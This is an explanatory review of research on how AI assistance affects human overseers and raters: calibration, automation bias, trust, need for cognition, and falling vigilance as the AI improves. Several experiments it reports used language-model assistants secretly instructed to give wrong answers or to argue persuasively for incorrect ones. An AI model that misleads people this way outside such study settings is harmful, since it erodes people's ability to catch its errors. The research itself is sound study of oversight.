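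The researchers measured each person's skill separately, using the photographs without AI estimates, which guards against regression to the mean. They also measured calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. Someone who is 75% confident on average and right about 75% of the photographs is perfectly calibrated. About 80% of people working without the AI were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

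The AI's estimates raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with low unaided accuracy gained more than others, as in the other levelling studies. But among equally accurate people, those with better calibration gained more. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained most. Those one standard deviation below average in accuracy and one above average in calibration gained nearly 10 points. Accurate people with poor calibration gained only about 3 points.

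Many people gave the AI too little weight. The AI did better than 94% of people who worked alone, and 68% of those who saw its estimates would have done better by following them. Poor performers tended to be poorly calibrated, so the people with most to gain from deferring to the AI were often reluctant to defer.

Caplin and colleagues estimated how much this reluctance limits levelling. They compared the predicted accuracy of someone a quarter of the way up the ranking with that of someone three-quarters of the way up:

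| | Actual calibration | Perfect calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5.84 points apart | 5.80 points apart |
| With AI | 3.86 points apart | 2.30 points apart |

AI help therefore narrowed the spread by 34%, and would have narrowed it by 61% if people had been perfectly calibrated. Calibration makes almost no difference without AI, because it matters here only for deciding when to follow the AI. The figures for perfect calibration come from a statistical model. Training can improve calibration, but Caplin and colleagues didn't test whether such training helps people use AI better.

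Better calibration has benefits, but it can also weaken oversight. Caplin and colleagues separated photographs that the AI judged correctly from those it misjudged. Less confident people were at a greater disadvantage when the AI was wrong, and more confident people when it was right. Making overconfident people less confident would probably lead them to follow the AI more often. That would raise their average accuracy if the AI is better than they are, but it could also lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

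The experiment measured skill and self-knowledge. Diligence could make little difference, because people needed only a few seconds for each face and had nothing to look up. Still, self-knowledge could affect careless overseers in a similar way. A fact-checker who hasn't opened a single source may know that their opinion of a claim is worth little. It would then be sensible to follow a good assistant, and doing so would bring their average accuracy closer to a careful colleague's. An overconfident fact-checker who skips the sources and trusts their own hunch benefits from neither checking nor the assistant.

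### Having access and using it

People also differ in whether they use an assistant at all. In *Human-AI Interaction in Creative Tasks*, Atzori, Corazzini and colleagues (2026) asked 360 people, mostly students in Venice, to write about 150 words on what they would create if they could make something just by thinking. Of these, 212 were randomly chosen to have the option of consulting ChatGPT. Independent readers rated each text's creativity from 1 to 10.

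Access to ChatGPT raised ratings by 0.3 points on average. People with access who sent at least one query scored 0.41 points higher than people without access, but those who sent none did no better. Ratings were highest among people who sent about eight queries.

The researchers randomised access but not use, so users and non-users may have differed from the start. People used the AI more if they had more experience with AI, and less if they owned more books. The same problem affects the peak at eight queries, since someone who sends fifteen may be doing so because they are struggling with the task.

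Unsurprisingly, people who don't open an AI tool don't benefit from it, but this matters for the design of AI assistance. If overseers have to ask for help, careless ones may not bother, and the help will go mainly to people who were already careful. Showing the AI's verdict automatically, as in pre-annotation, gives careless overseers the help without any effort on their part.

Atzori and colleagues also found a hint that AI weakens the link between effort and results. Without AI, ratings were about 0.14 points higher for every extra 100 characters of text. With AI, the difference was about a third as large and could have been due to chance. But length is a crude measure of effort, because fluent writers also produce longer texts and ChatGPT may have added some of the length.

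Tying pay to quality had little effect on effort or results. Participants in a lottery whose prize didn't depend on the quality of their text had similar ratings and similar use of ChatGPT to those who earned more for better work. Perhaps a 15-minute laboratory task is too short and too novel for people to become careless. A contractor who rates chatbot answers all day works in rather different conditions.

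### From skill to care

None of these experiments sorted people by diligence, but most of them recorded something related to it.

| Study | How researchers sorted people | Closest sign of diligence |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Skill and experience in the job | How closely agents followed suggestions |
| Ni and colleagues | Earlier customer ratings | Time away from the chat, delays in replying |
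| Noy and Zhang | Grade on an unaided task | Time spent editing the AI's text |
| Cruces and colleagues | Education | Time on the task, copying |
| Otis and colleagues | Earlier revenue and profit | Conscientiousness score, number of messages |
| Caplin and colleagues | Unaided accuracy and calibration | None |
| Atzori and colleagues | Use of the AI, a test of creative thinking | Number of queries, length of text |

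Earlier performance usually reflects both skill and care. A support agent with poor ratings may not know the rules on refunds, or may not read customers' messages properly. A low grade on a first writing task could come from a weak writer or a hurried one. Some of the levelling in these studies may therefore be between careful and careless people, but the published results don't show how much.

AI that helps less skilled workers catch up may or may not do the same for careless ones, depending on what it supplies. The support assistant seems to have supplied knowledge, which helps people who lack it. A careless expert already knows how to spot a faulty refund claim, and being told again won't make them read the claim. Gains among less skilled workers from this kind of help are therefore weak evidence that AI would help careless overseers catch up.

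If the AI supplies finished work, the levelling should extend to careless people too. Two people who submit the same ChatGPT draft get much the same grade, whether their unaided drafts would have differed because of talent or effort. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, people who spent longer editing after pasting in ChatGPT's text got no better grades, which supports this directly. A correct verdict is the overseer's equivalent of a finished draft, so showing verdicts from an accurate assistant should bring careless raters closer to careful ones on average.

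That expectation doesn't apply when the AI is wrong. The levelling studies mostly score overall output, which can hide a growing gap on those cases, as in the earlier two-rater example. Caplin and colleagues separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong, but they compared people by confidence rather than care.

Copying the AI's output is also less useful in oversight than in a task like writing. A marketer who submits ChatGPT's press release unchanged still delivers a usable press release, but a rater who submits the assistant's verdict unchanged adds nothing, because the developer could have used that verdict without paying the rater. If two raters become equally accurate by copying the assistant, their agreement is not evidence that either checked anything.

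Finally, diligence can change during an experiment much more easily than skill can. Recruiters and illustrators, for example, checked less in experiments with AI help. An experiment can treat people's education as fixed while they use the assistant, but one that sorts them by diligence would have to measure it again once they have the assistant, because the careful people may have become less careful.

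## Which people catch the AI's errors

People who trust AI less tend to catch more of its errors, and so do people who score well on reasoning tests. The evidence that diligence helps is much weaker. Studies usually use need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, as a proxy for diligence, and in several experiments it made no detectable difference. Where it did help, this was partly because people who enjoy thinking asked the AI less often.

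### How a wrong suggestion becomes a person's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information or one's own judgment. The idea comes from research on pilots who rely on automated cockpit aids and operators who monitor industrial plants. Psychologists in that field distinguish two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when a programmer overlooks a bug because the AI's critique didn't list it. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a fact-checker accepts the verdict "accurate" even though the quoted source contradicts it.

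Several steps determine whether an AI's wrong suggestion becomes a person's answer. The person asks for the suggestion, or the software shows it unasked. They may already have their own view, and if it differs from the AI's, they may notice the conflict. They then decide whether to check, though a check may not reveal the error. Finally, they have to reject the suggestion and find a better answer. Diligence matters most when people decide whether to form their own view and whether to check. Skill determines whether the check works and whether the replacement is right. Trust can prevent a check, because someone who assumes the AI is right sees no reason to make one.

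Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's answer with hardly any thought. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool but keep thinking, as they might with a calculator. Because their experiments couldn't observe people's thoughts, Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that a person took from the AI as surrender, even if the person thought hard about it and found the AI's explanation convincing.

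### An assistant that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave used puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Across three experiments and a small extra online sample, 1,372 people tried seven puzzles each. Those with access to the assistant, a chat window running GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

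In Study 1, 121 people at a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People who followed its wrong advice brought the group's score about 14 points below that of people working alone, which is overreliance in the strict sense.

People opened the chat on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. So when the assistant was wrong, about 42% of all answers were wrong answers taken from it. Access to the assistant also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who happened to get more wrong answers from it weren't noticeably less confident.

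After the puzzles, participants filled in questionnaires on trust in AI and need for cognition. They also took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. The table shows how the odds of three outcomes changed for each standard deviation higher a person scored. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and 1 means they stayed the same.

| Trait | Consulting the assistant | Following wrong advice after consulting | Being right when the assistant was wrong |
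|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | 1.64 | 3.47 | 0.36 |
| Need for cognition | 0.65 | 0.74 (could be chance) | 1.86 |
| Fluid intelligence | 0.70 (could be chance) | 0.23 | 1.96 |

Someone with a one-in-three chance of solving a puzzle when the assistant is wrong would have about a 48% chance if their need for cognition were one standard deviation higher. If their trust in AI were one standard deviation higher instead, their chance would be about 15%.

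Need for cognition and fluid intelligence seem to help at different steps. In this experiment, people with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoyed thinking, consulted the assistant less, but there was no clear sign that they rejected more of its wrong answers once they had seen them. People with higher fluid intelligence did reject more. Fluid intelligence is closer to skill than to diligence, so skill helped people reject wrong answers here.

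The difference matters for oversight because raters often can't choose whether to see the AI's verdict. If the software displays it automatically, people who would rather work a case out for themselves can no longer avoid its influence by not asking for it.

### People who often asked and people who rarely did

In Study 2, 485 people could use the assistant for all but one puzzle, and about half had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Shaw and Nave compared the 315 people who used the chat at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. In Study 3, they made the same comparison among 450 people online, but replaced the time limit with pay and feedback. About half of the participants earned 20 cents and an entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

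| | Often asked, AI right | Often asked, AI wrong | Rarely asked, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.0% | 20.4% | 51.5% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 71.3% | 12.1% | 34.0% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 77.2% | 26.8% | 44.7% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 84.8% | 40.6% | 64.6% |

Without a time limit, the frequent users scored about 31 points lower than the others when the assistant was wrong and about 29 points higher when it was right. Since it was wrong about half the time, both groups solved roughly half the puzzles overall. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, the frequent users would have solved 74% of the puzzles, while the others would still have solved about 51%. The overall scores would then have favoured the frequent users even though they missed far more of the assistant's mistakes, much as in the earlier two-rater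 example.

The time limit narrowed the gap between people who rarely asked the assistant and those who often did, from 31 points to 22 on puzzles where it was wrong, but only because the rare users lost more than 17 points. Frequent users lost 8 or 9, whether the assistant was right or wrong.

People who rarely asked the AI were not necessarily careful, because that group also includes anyone who typed the first number that came to mind without opening the chat. In Study 2, frequent and rare users had almost identical fluid intelligence. They differed most in trust, which averaged 4.44 among frequent users and 3.45 among the others. Frequent users also had slightly lower need for cognition, but the test behind that result appears to count each person once per puzzle, which makes the result look more certain than it is. In a separate analysis of the same link, the result could have been due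 to chance. Because people chose how often to ask, an unmeasured trait, such as a liking for maths puzzles, may explain part of the difference in accuracy.

In Study 3, people who had consulted the assistant rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers with pay and feedback, compared with 20.0% without them. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they hadn't just become suspicious of everything. Frequent users still did 44 points better when the assistant was right than when it was wrong. On puzzles where it was wrong, people who rarely consulted it outscored frequent users by 15 points without pay and feedback and by 19 points with them. Both groups did better with the incentives, and there is no sign that the gap between them closed, though its small increase could easily be chance.

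These results may not carry over to real oversight, because the assistant's wrong answer was always the tempting one. When the assistant was wrong, a person whose first thought was 10 cents saw it give the same answer, so no disagreement prompted them to check. Everything needed to solve the puzzle was also on the screen, so people could check the answer by thinking for another minute, whereas verifying a claim can mean opening three web pages. Few companies would give raters an assistant that is wrong half the time. If it erred once in twenty cases, people would have fewer chances to learn to check it.

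### Feedback without pay, and pay without feedback

Study 3 introduced pay and feedback together, so it can't show which of them made people reject more wrong advice. Two other sets of experiments from 2026 tested them separately.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of feedback without paying students for accuracy. Students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the third experiment, it was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence.

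Students who learned the right answer after every conversation gave in to the consistently wrong adviser 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who got no feedback. Without feedback, students were no less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong four times (48%) than one that had been right four times (38%).

Feedback worked less well when people were unsure of their own answer. The last conversation in the first experiment was about a question on which the student had little confidence. After four wrong answers in a row, with feedback each time, the adviser still persuaded 61% of students, though those same students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. People can apparently notice that an adviser is bad and still follow it when they have no better idea.

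*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong. The third study tested pay without feedback. Some people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people who could consult the AI, these stakes raised correct answers from 11% to 16%, which was still below the 27% or 28% that people without access got right, with or without the stakes.

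The experiments with films also show how AI affects the decision whether to answer, which the puzzles hid. In the first study, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while people with access to it declined only 6% of the time. In the last study, the advice appeared automatically, and even with money at stake people declined 7% of the time, compared with 39% without AI. A rater who would otherwise have skipped a doubtful case or marked it as unclear may therefore submit the AI's wrong verdict. Marcoccia and colleagues mainly compared conditions rather than kinds of people, so their results show how hard it is to resist a ready-made answer but don't identify which people manage to do so.

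### Whether people who enjoy thinking catch more errors

Shaw and Nave have the strongest evidence that need for cognition helps people even after they have seen a wrong answer. Across all their experiments, they pooled the cases where someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. People followed the wrong answer in 73.2% of these cases, rejected it and found the right one in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The odds of following the wrong answer rather than correcting it were about half as high with each additional standard deviation of need for cognition, more than 60% lower with each of fluid intelligence, and more than four times as high with each of trust in AI.

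The individual studies support this less strongly than the pooled result does. Need for cognition didn't reliably predict whether people followed advice in Study 1 or Study 2, and fluid intelligence didn't in Study 2, whereas trust did in both. The studies don't contradict the pooled result, because pooling can reveal an effect that smaller samples miss. But a manager who used the need for cognition questionnaire to select raters would be relying on an effect that didn't show up reliably in either study alone.

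Studies by other researchers mostly found less evidence of differences between people. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people could choose whether to use AI on each task. Need for cognition didn't predict how often they used it, which conflicts with Study 1 of the puzzles. Favourable attitudes to AI did predict how often they used it, and annotators' attitudes may matter in a similar way.

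Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 50 students 14 programming problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion. Six of the suggestions contained planted errors, such as a loop with the wrong condition. Students with higher need for cognition made better decisions overall about which suggestions to follow (a correlation of 0.37). They rejected fewer of the good suggestions (less "underreliance"), but need for cognition didn't significantly predict how many of the faulty ones they accepted. Knowledge of programming showed the same pattern.

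However, the sample was small. With 50 people, a correlation must reach about 0.28 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a modest benefit on the faulty suggestions. The questionnaire also asked specifically about thinking through programming problems, so it may have partly measured interest in programming.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications, most of them with an AI's prediction and some also with explanations. Among people who saw explanations, those with high need for cognition were no more accurate than those with low need for cognition, and found the task no less tiring. But this comparison combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so it could hide a benefit when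 the AI was wrong. Cau and Spano also excluded anyone who failed any of five attention checks, which probably removed the most careless participants.

Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found no evidence that need for cognition, the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking, affected overreliance, perhaps because the hard mazes were so difficult that nearly everyone relied on the AI. Pitts and colleagues nevertheless cite this paper as evidence that people with high need for cognition overrely less. In a nutrition study by Buçinca and colleagues, people with high need for cognition did perform better, though some of the study's interfaces forced people to think before they accepted the AI's advice.

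The best evidence outside the puzzles comes from the experiments with advisers that argued for set answers. Jones and colleagues pooled their first three experiments and found that each standard deviation of need for cognition made people 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. This effect is small. In the third experiment, feedback reduced the consistently wrong adviser's success by 27 points, about seven times as much. The 3.9-point figure also combines right and wrong advice, so some of the resistance kept people from learning they were wrong.

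These experiments suggest that need for cognition gives some protection against AI errors, but probably not much once people have seen the AI's answer. Need for cognition is only a stand-in for diligence, and none of the experiments recorded how thoroughly each person checked, so they don't show that diligence gives little protection.

### Trust as a cause and as a consequence

Trust predicts overreliance more consistently than any other trait in these studies, but whether trust causes overreliance is less clear. Shaw and Nave measured trust after people had finished the puzzles. Someone who had just followed the assistant on five puzzles, without learning that it was wrong on three of them, might well report trusting AI more as a result.

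Pitts and colleagues measured students' general trust in AI before the programming problems and their trust in the chatbot afterwards. General trust didn't predict how many faulty suggestions students accepted. But students who trusted the chatbot more afterwards had accepted more faulty suggestions (a correlation of 0.44), as had students who were more satisfied with it. The two trust measures differ slightly, but the results fit the idea that students came to trust the chatbot while working with it. Pitts and colleagues suggest that trust and acceptance reinforce each other, so each accepted suggestion makes the next one easier to accept.

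If people come to trust advice largely by accepting it, screening raters for scepticism before they start would achieve little. A sceptic who accepts a few hundred correct verdicts in a row may become as trusting as anyone else within a week.

The students had some idea of their own overreliance. Those who reported more of it, for example by saying they had accepted suggestions without understanding them, tended to have accepted more faulty suggestions (correlation 0.36). Asking raters how they worked may therefore reveal a little about how careful they are, though people have less reason to be honest when their job depends on the answer.

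### Experts who resist good advice

People who consider themselves experts may be no better than others at catching an AI's errors. Jones and colleagues asked students to rate their own expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more accurate before they talked to the adviser, but they were no better at resisting persuasion.

Students who started with the right answer were harder to mislead when they were more confident in it. The model's estimated chance of persuading them fell from 82% when they were 50% confident to 60% when they were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to correctness, since 45% of the answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

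Self-rated experts do resist advice in some settings, even when it is good. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Every decision had two good options, and the AI only ever recommended one of those. It advised some people on every decision. It withheld advice from the others on two of the eight, and the instructions explained that it would advise only when its input was likely to help. The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

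| | AI always advises | AI sometimes abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Abstention reduced the difference between the two groups from 35 points to 15. The drop among non-experts could be due to chance, but the difference in how the two groups responded is more reliable. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute that difference to mental effort. People who are confident in their own judgment find it tiring to keep weighing the AI's advice against it, and an AI that sometimes withholds advice reduces that effort.

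The AI's advice was always sound, so this experiment tests underreliance and doesn't show who catches errors. If the AI's abstentions make experts more receptive to its advice in general, they may accept more of its wrong advice as well as more of its right advice. Whether that helps overall depends on how many of its errors the AI withholds.

A company that wants overseers who catch errors should look at the difference between how often a person follows the AI's right advice and how often they follow its wrong advice, not just at how often they disagree with it. For people who consulted the assistant in Shaw and Nave's third study, that difference was about 8 points without pay and feedback and 35 points with them. None of the questionnaires separates people nearly that sharply, so the conditions overseers work under may matter more than the kind of people hired.

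## How better AI changes the effort people put into checking

As an AI improves, people find fewer errors each time they check its work, but checking takes as much effort as before, so they have less reason to do it. Those who find checking most tiresome will probably stop first. Better AI could therefore widen the gap between careful and careless overseers for a while, then close it once the careful ones stop checking too. The experiments support only part of this. Illustrators with AI help stopped work much earlier, but recruiters with a fairly accurate AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with none.

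### When a check is worth making

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will check an AI's answer only if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × value of catching it > cost of the check.

The value of catching an error is what the checker gains from it, such as a bonus or a clear conscience, and may be far less than what the employer would lose from the error. The downsides of checking include boredom as well as the time it takes.

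Suppose two equally skilled reviewers catch 80% of errors when they check, and each values a caught error at $1. The first reviewer considers the effort of a check equivalent to losing 4 cents, and the second, who hates the work, puts it at 16 cents. Checking is worthwhile for the first reviewer if the AI is wrong more than 5% of the time, because the average value of a check at that error rate is 0.05 × 0.8 × $1, or 4 cents. The same calculation gives the second reviewer a threshold of 20%.

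| AI's error rate | Who checks | Errors left, first reviewer | Errors left, second reviewer | Gap on AI-wrong cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both | 5% of cases | 5% of cases | 0 points |
| 10% | First only | 2% of cases | 10% of cases | 80 points |
| 3% | Neither | 3% of cases | 3% of cases | 0 points |

The earlier two-rater model held each person's rate of checking fixed, so the AI's accuracy had no effect on the gap between them in cases where the AI is wrong. In this model, that gap opens and then closes as the AI improves. A better AI can also make a reviewer's finished work worse. The second reviewer leaves twice as many errors when the AI's error rate falls from 25% to 10%, and the first reviewer leaves more errors when it falls from 10% to 3%.

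Real reviewers switch more gradually, partly because some cases look more doubtful than others. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua applies similar reasoning to single cases. A recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and studies the application only if the score leaves enough doubt. If the burden of studying it is a tenth as large as the benefit of a correct decision, the recruiter studies it only when between 10% and 90% sure that the candidate is good. A more precise AI leaves fewer cases in that range. If recruiters always decide correctly after studying an application, the worst results come from an AI of middling precision, because recruiters ignore a useless AI and study the applications themselves, and they can safely copy a perfect one.

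People also overestimate how much time an AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, participants did simple tasks, such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. They expected a chatbot to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5 seconds, which could have been chance. Using it also made them more likely to use it again. After two tasks with AI, people chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started without it. The study didn't test how people check answers, but a reviewer who similarly overestimates the time saved by skipping a check will stop checking too soon.

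### Less effort and an unreliable assistant

Aouad and colleagues model how people choose their effort when an AI does part of the work. The total input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a),

where e is the person's effort, s is their skill, a is the amount of help from the AI, and h rises with both skill and help. The input produces output p(x), with diminishing returns, and effort costs the person γe. They choose the effort that makes output minus this cost as large as possible.

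With an AI that always works, the person keeps adding effort until one more unit would raise output by less than γ. That happens at the same total input, x*, whether the input comes from effort, skill or the AI. Effort is therefore x* − h(s, a), or zero if skill and AI already supply more than x*. Say x* is 10, skill is 4 and h adds skill and AI help. The person puts in 6 units of effort without AI, 3 if the AI supplies 3, and none if it supplies 8. As the AI supplies more, output stays the same until effort reaches zero and then rises, so the fall in effort does no harm.

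An unreliable AI can do harm, because people have to choose their effort before they know whether the AI will work. Suppose output equals input up to a maximum of 1, skill is 0.2 and γ is 0.3.

| AI | Effort | Output if AI works | Output if AI fails | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | – | – | 1 |
| Supplies 0.5, works 80% of the time | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Supplies 0.8, works 80% of the time | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
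| Supplies 0.8, works 60% of the time | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strong AI that works 80% of the time leads to worse results than a weaker AI, a less reliable one or none at all. Effort alongside the strong AI adds to output only when the AI fails. If it fails 40% of the time, a unit of effort adds 0.4 to output on average, which is more than the 0.3 the person loses by making it. If it fails 20% of the time, the unit adds only 0.2, so the person does nothing. The checking inequality applies here too, and the choice is sensible because the person gives up 0.16 of output but avoids effort that would have lost them 0.24.

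A stronger AI doesn't always lower output. For smooth production functions, the result depends on how fast the benefit of extra input shrinks, which economists measure with the ratio −p″(x)/p′(x). If this ratio rises with input, making an unreliable AI stronger lowers average output as long as the person still makes some effort, but if the ratio falls, a stronger AI always raises output. The problem also disappears if people can see that the AI has failed before they decide how hard to work. Reviewers do see the AI's answer first, but they need skill to recognise a failure.

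### How skills can split into two groups

Aouad and colleagues therefore add a version in which people judge whether the AI has worked before choosing their effort. Someone with no skill judges correctly half the time, and more skilled people do better. Skill grows faster the more effort people make, and it decays at a steady rate.

If the strong AI from the example works 90% of the time, someone who can't tell good output from bad knows only that effort has a 10% chance of being useful, so they make none. Someone who can tell perfectly makes an effort in the 10% of cases where the AI fails, so only the skilled person gets any practice. Without AI, the unskilled person would get more practice, because they would need more effort to reach the same output.

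Over time this can leave few people in the middle. In an example with three levels of skill, people slip down a level at a rate of 2 per year. People at the bottom make no effort and move up at a rate of 1 per year, while people in the middle can spot failures and move up at a rate of 4. In the long run, 40% of people are at the bottom, 20% in the middle and 40% at the top.

For skills to split, effort has to rise with skill over some range. If the AI is reliable enough that an unskilled person makes no effort, people must therefore learn to spot failures before they become so skilled that they need no extra effort. In the example, a person has to judge the AI's output correctly about 79% of the time before a suspected failure is worth acting on. If the AI works 99% of the time, they have to be right about 98% of the time, because most suspected failures would otherwise be false alarms. Skills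 can also split when the AI fails more than half the time, but the conditions are stricter. Even then, the split appears only at some rates of decay and for some sets of skill levels. It never appears if everyone judges the AI equally well.

People in the model differ in skill but have the same γ. A difference in diligence, represented by different values of γ, could start a similar split. With γ at 0.05, even someone who couldn't judge the AI's output would keep working alongside an AI that fails 10% of the time, and would improve with practice. An equally unskilled person with γ at 0.3 would stop working alongside it.

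### Recruiters who worked harder with a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the effect of AI quality on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications to pick out candidates with strong maths skills. Recruiters could click on parts of an application to read them. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey of adults that included a maths test, so every decision had a known right answer. The recruiters knew roughly how accurate their assigned AI was. They judged four applications alone, then eight with the AI and feedback, then 32 with the AI but no feedback. The main results come from this last stage.

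| Recruiter's AI | Correct decisions | Time per application |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 30.2 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 18.8 seconds |
| Right more than 99% of the time | 84.8% | 18.8 seconds |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. Nearly all of that difference came from extra effort with the weaker AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than those with no AI, which could be chance, and every group clicked about eight times per application. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recruiters with the better AI tried less than they would have alone, although it is famous as a case of good AI making people lazy.

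The harm to accuracy is also less clear than the experiment's reputation suggests. Recruiters with high-quality AI scored about 2 points higher than those with no AI, although Mollick writes in *Why great AI produces lazy humans* that they made worse decisions. The one-point difference between recruiters using the 75% and 85% AIs could easily be chance. The evidence for a difference is somewhat stronger, but still borderline, on a ten-point score that also counts recruiters' confidence.

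Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters who accepted everything from the better AI would have been right 85% of the time. Their own judgment therefore lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more warmly ("very pleased" rather than "pleased"), so recruiters may have responded to the tone as much as to the accuracy.

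Dell'Acqua compared recruiters by experience, which is closer to skill than to diligence. With the 75% AI, recruiters with considerable hiring experience spent 10.9 extra seconds, compared with 9.2 for the others. Recruiters who had used AI in hiring before spent 16.0 extra seconds, compared with 7.0 for those who hadn't. Both differences could be due to chance. The main results also leave out 19 people who failed a simple attention check, though Dell'Acqua reports that including them gives consistent results. A better way to sort recruiters by care would be to compare how much they read during the first four applications, which everyone did without AI.

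### Illustrators who stopped early

Effort fell much more clearly among illustrators. In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 of them could use an image generator and the other 51 couldn't. They could win prizes of up to 10,000 yuan for good work. The researchers recorded the artists at work and took snapshots every 15 minutes, which experts scored from 0 to 100.

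Artists who used the AI averaged 53 points after 15 minutes, a score that took an hour without it. But their pictures improved little after the first hour, and AI made no clear difference to quality among those who worked the full 150 minutes. Access to the AI cut the time artists spent by 24 minutes on average.

The artists differed in how much AI changed the time they spent. Without AI, they mostly worked up to the time limit. With it, many stopped after about an hour, while others still worked for most of the time available. About 77% of the users spent less time than on their first picture. The size of the cut was similar among stronger and weaker artists, so skill doesn't explain who cut their effort. Chen and colleagues measured effort much more directly than most studies do, but they didn't identify which personal traits distinguished the artists who stopped early.

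The AI may have revealed differences in persistence that were already there. When nearly everyone works until the clock runs out, a person who would have stopped at 160 minutes looks the same as one who would have gone on for five hours. Artists seem to have decided when to stop in much the same way with and without AI. An artist whose picture had improved by 10 points less in the previous 15 minutes was about 3 percentage points more likely to stop. The AI changed how much artists gained from another 15 minutes, and some apparently needed a larger gain to keep going.

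Stopping early did little damage on average. Quality rose slightly, possibly by chance, and artists who worked longer with AI no longer produced better pictures. But 36% of users did worse than on their first picture, and most of them had also spent less time. Artists had some idea of what they were giving up because they could see the picture, whereas a reviewer who stops checking doesn't see the errors they miss.

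### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if they want to find it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

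Fewer errors can get through with a better AI even if reviewers become less alert. If reviewers missed 7% of the errors made by an AI that was wrong in half of 1,000 cases, they would miss 35 of its 500 errors. If they missed 30% of the errors made by an AI that was wrong in 1% of those cases, they would miss 3 of its 10 errors. Had they stayed as alert as they were with the first AI, they would have missed fewer than one on average.

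Professionals are also prone to the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence from radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, and calls the effect stubborn. Radiologists initially miss an estimated 20–40% of cancers in breast screening, and *The message matters* cites research that identifies rarity as one cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks.

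One possible reason people miss rare errors is an unintentional lapse in diligence. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their attention drifts. Intrinsic motivation reduces the effect, so rare errors may be a bigger problem for people who care little about the task.

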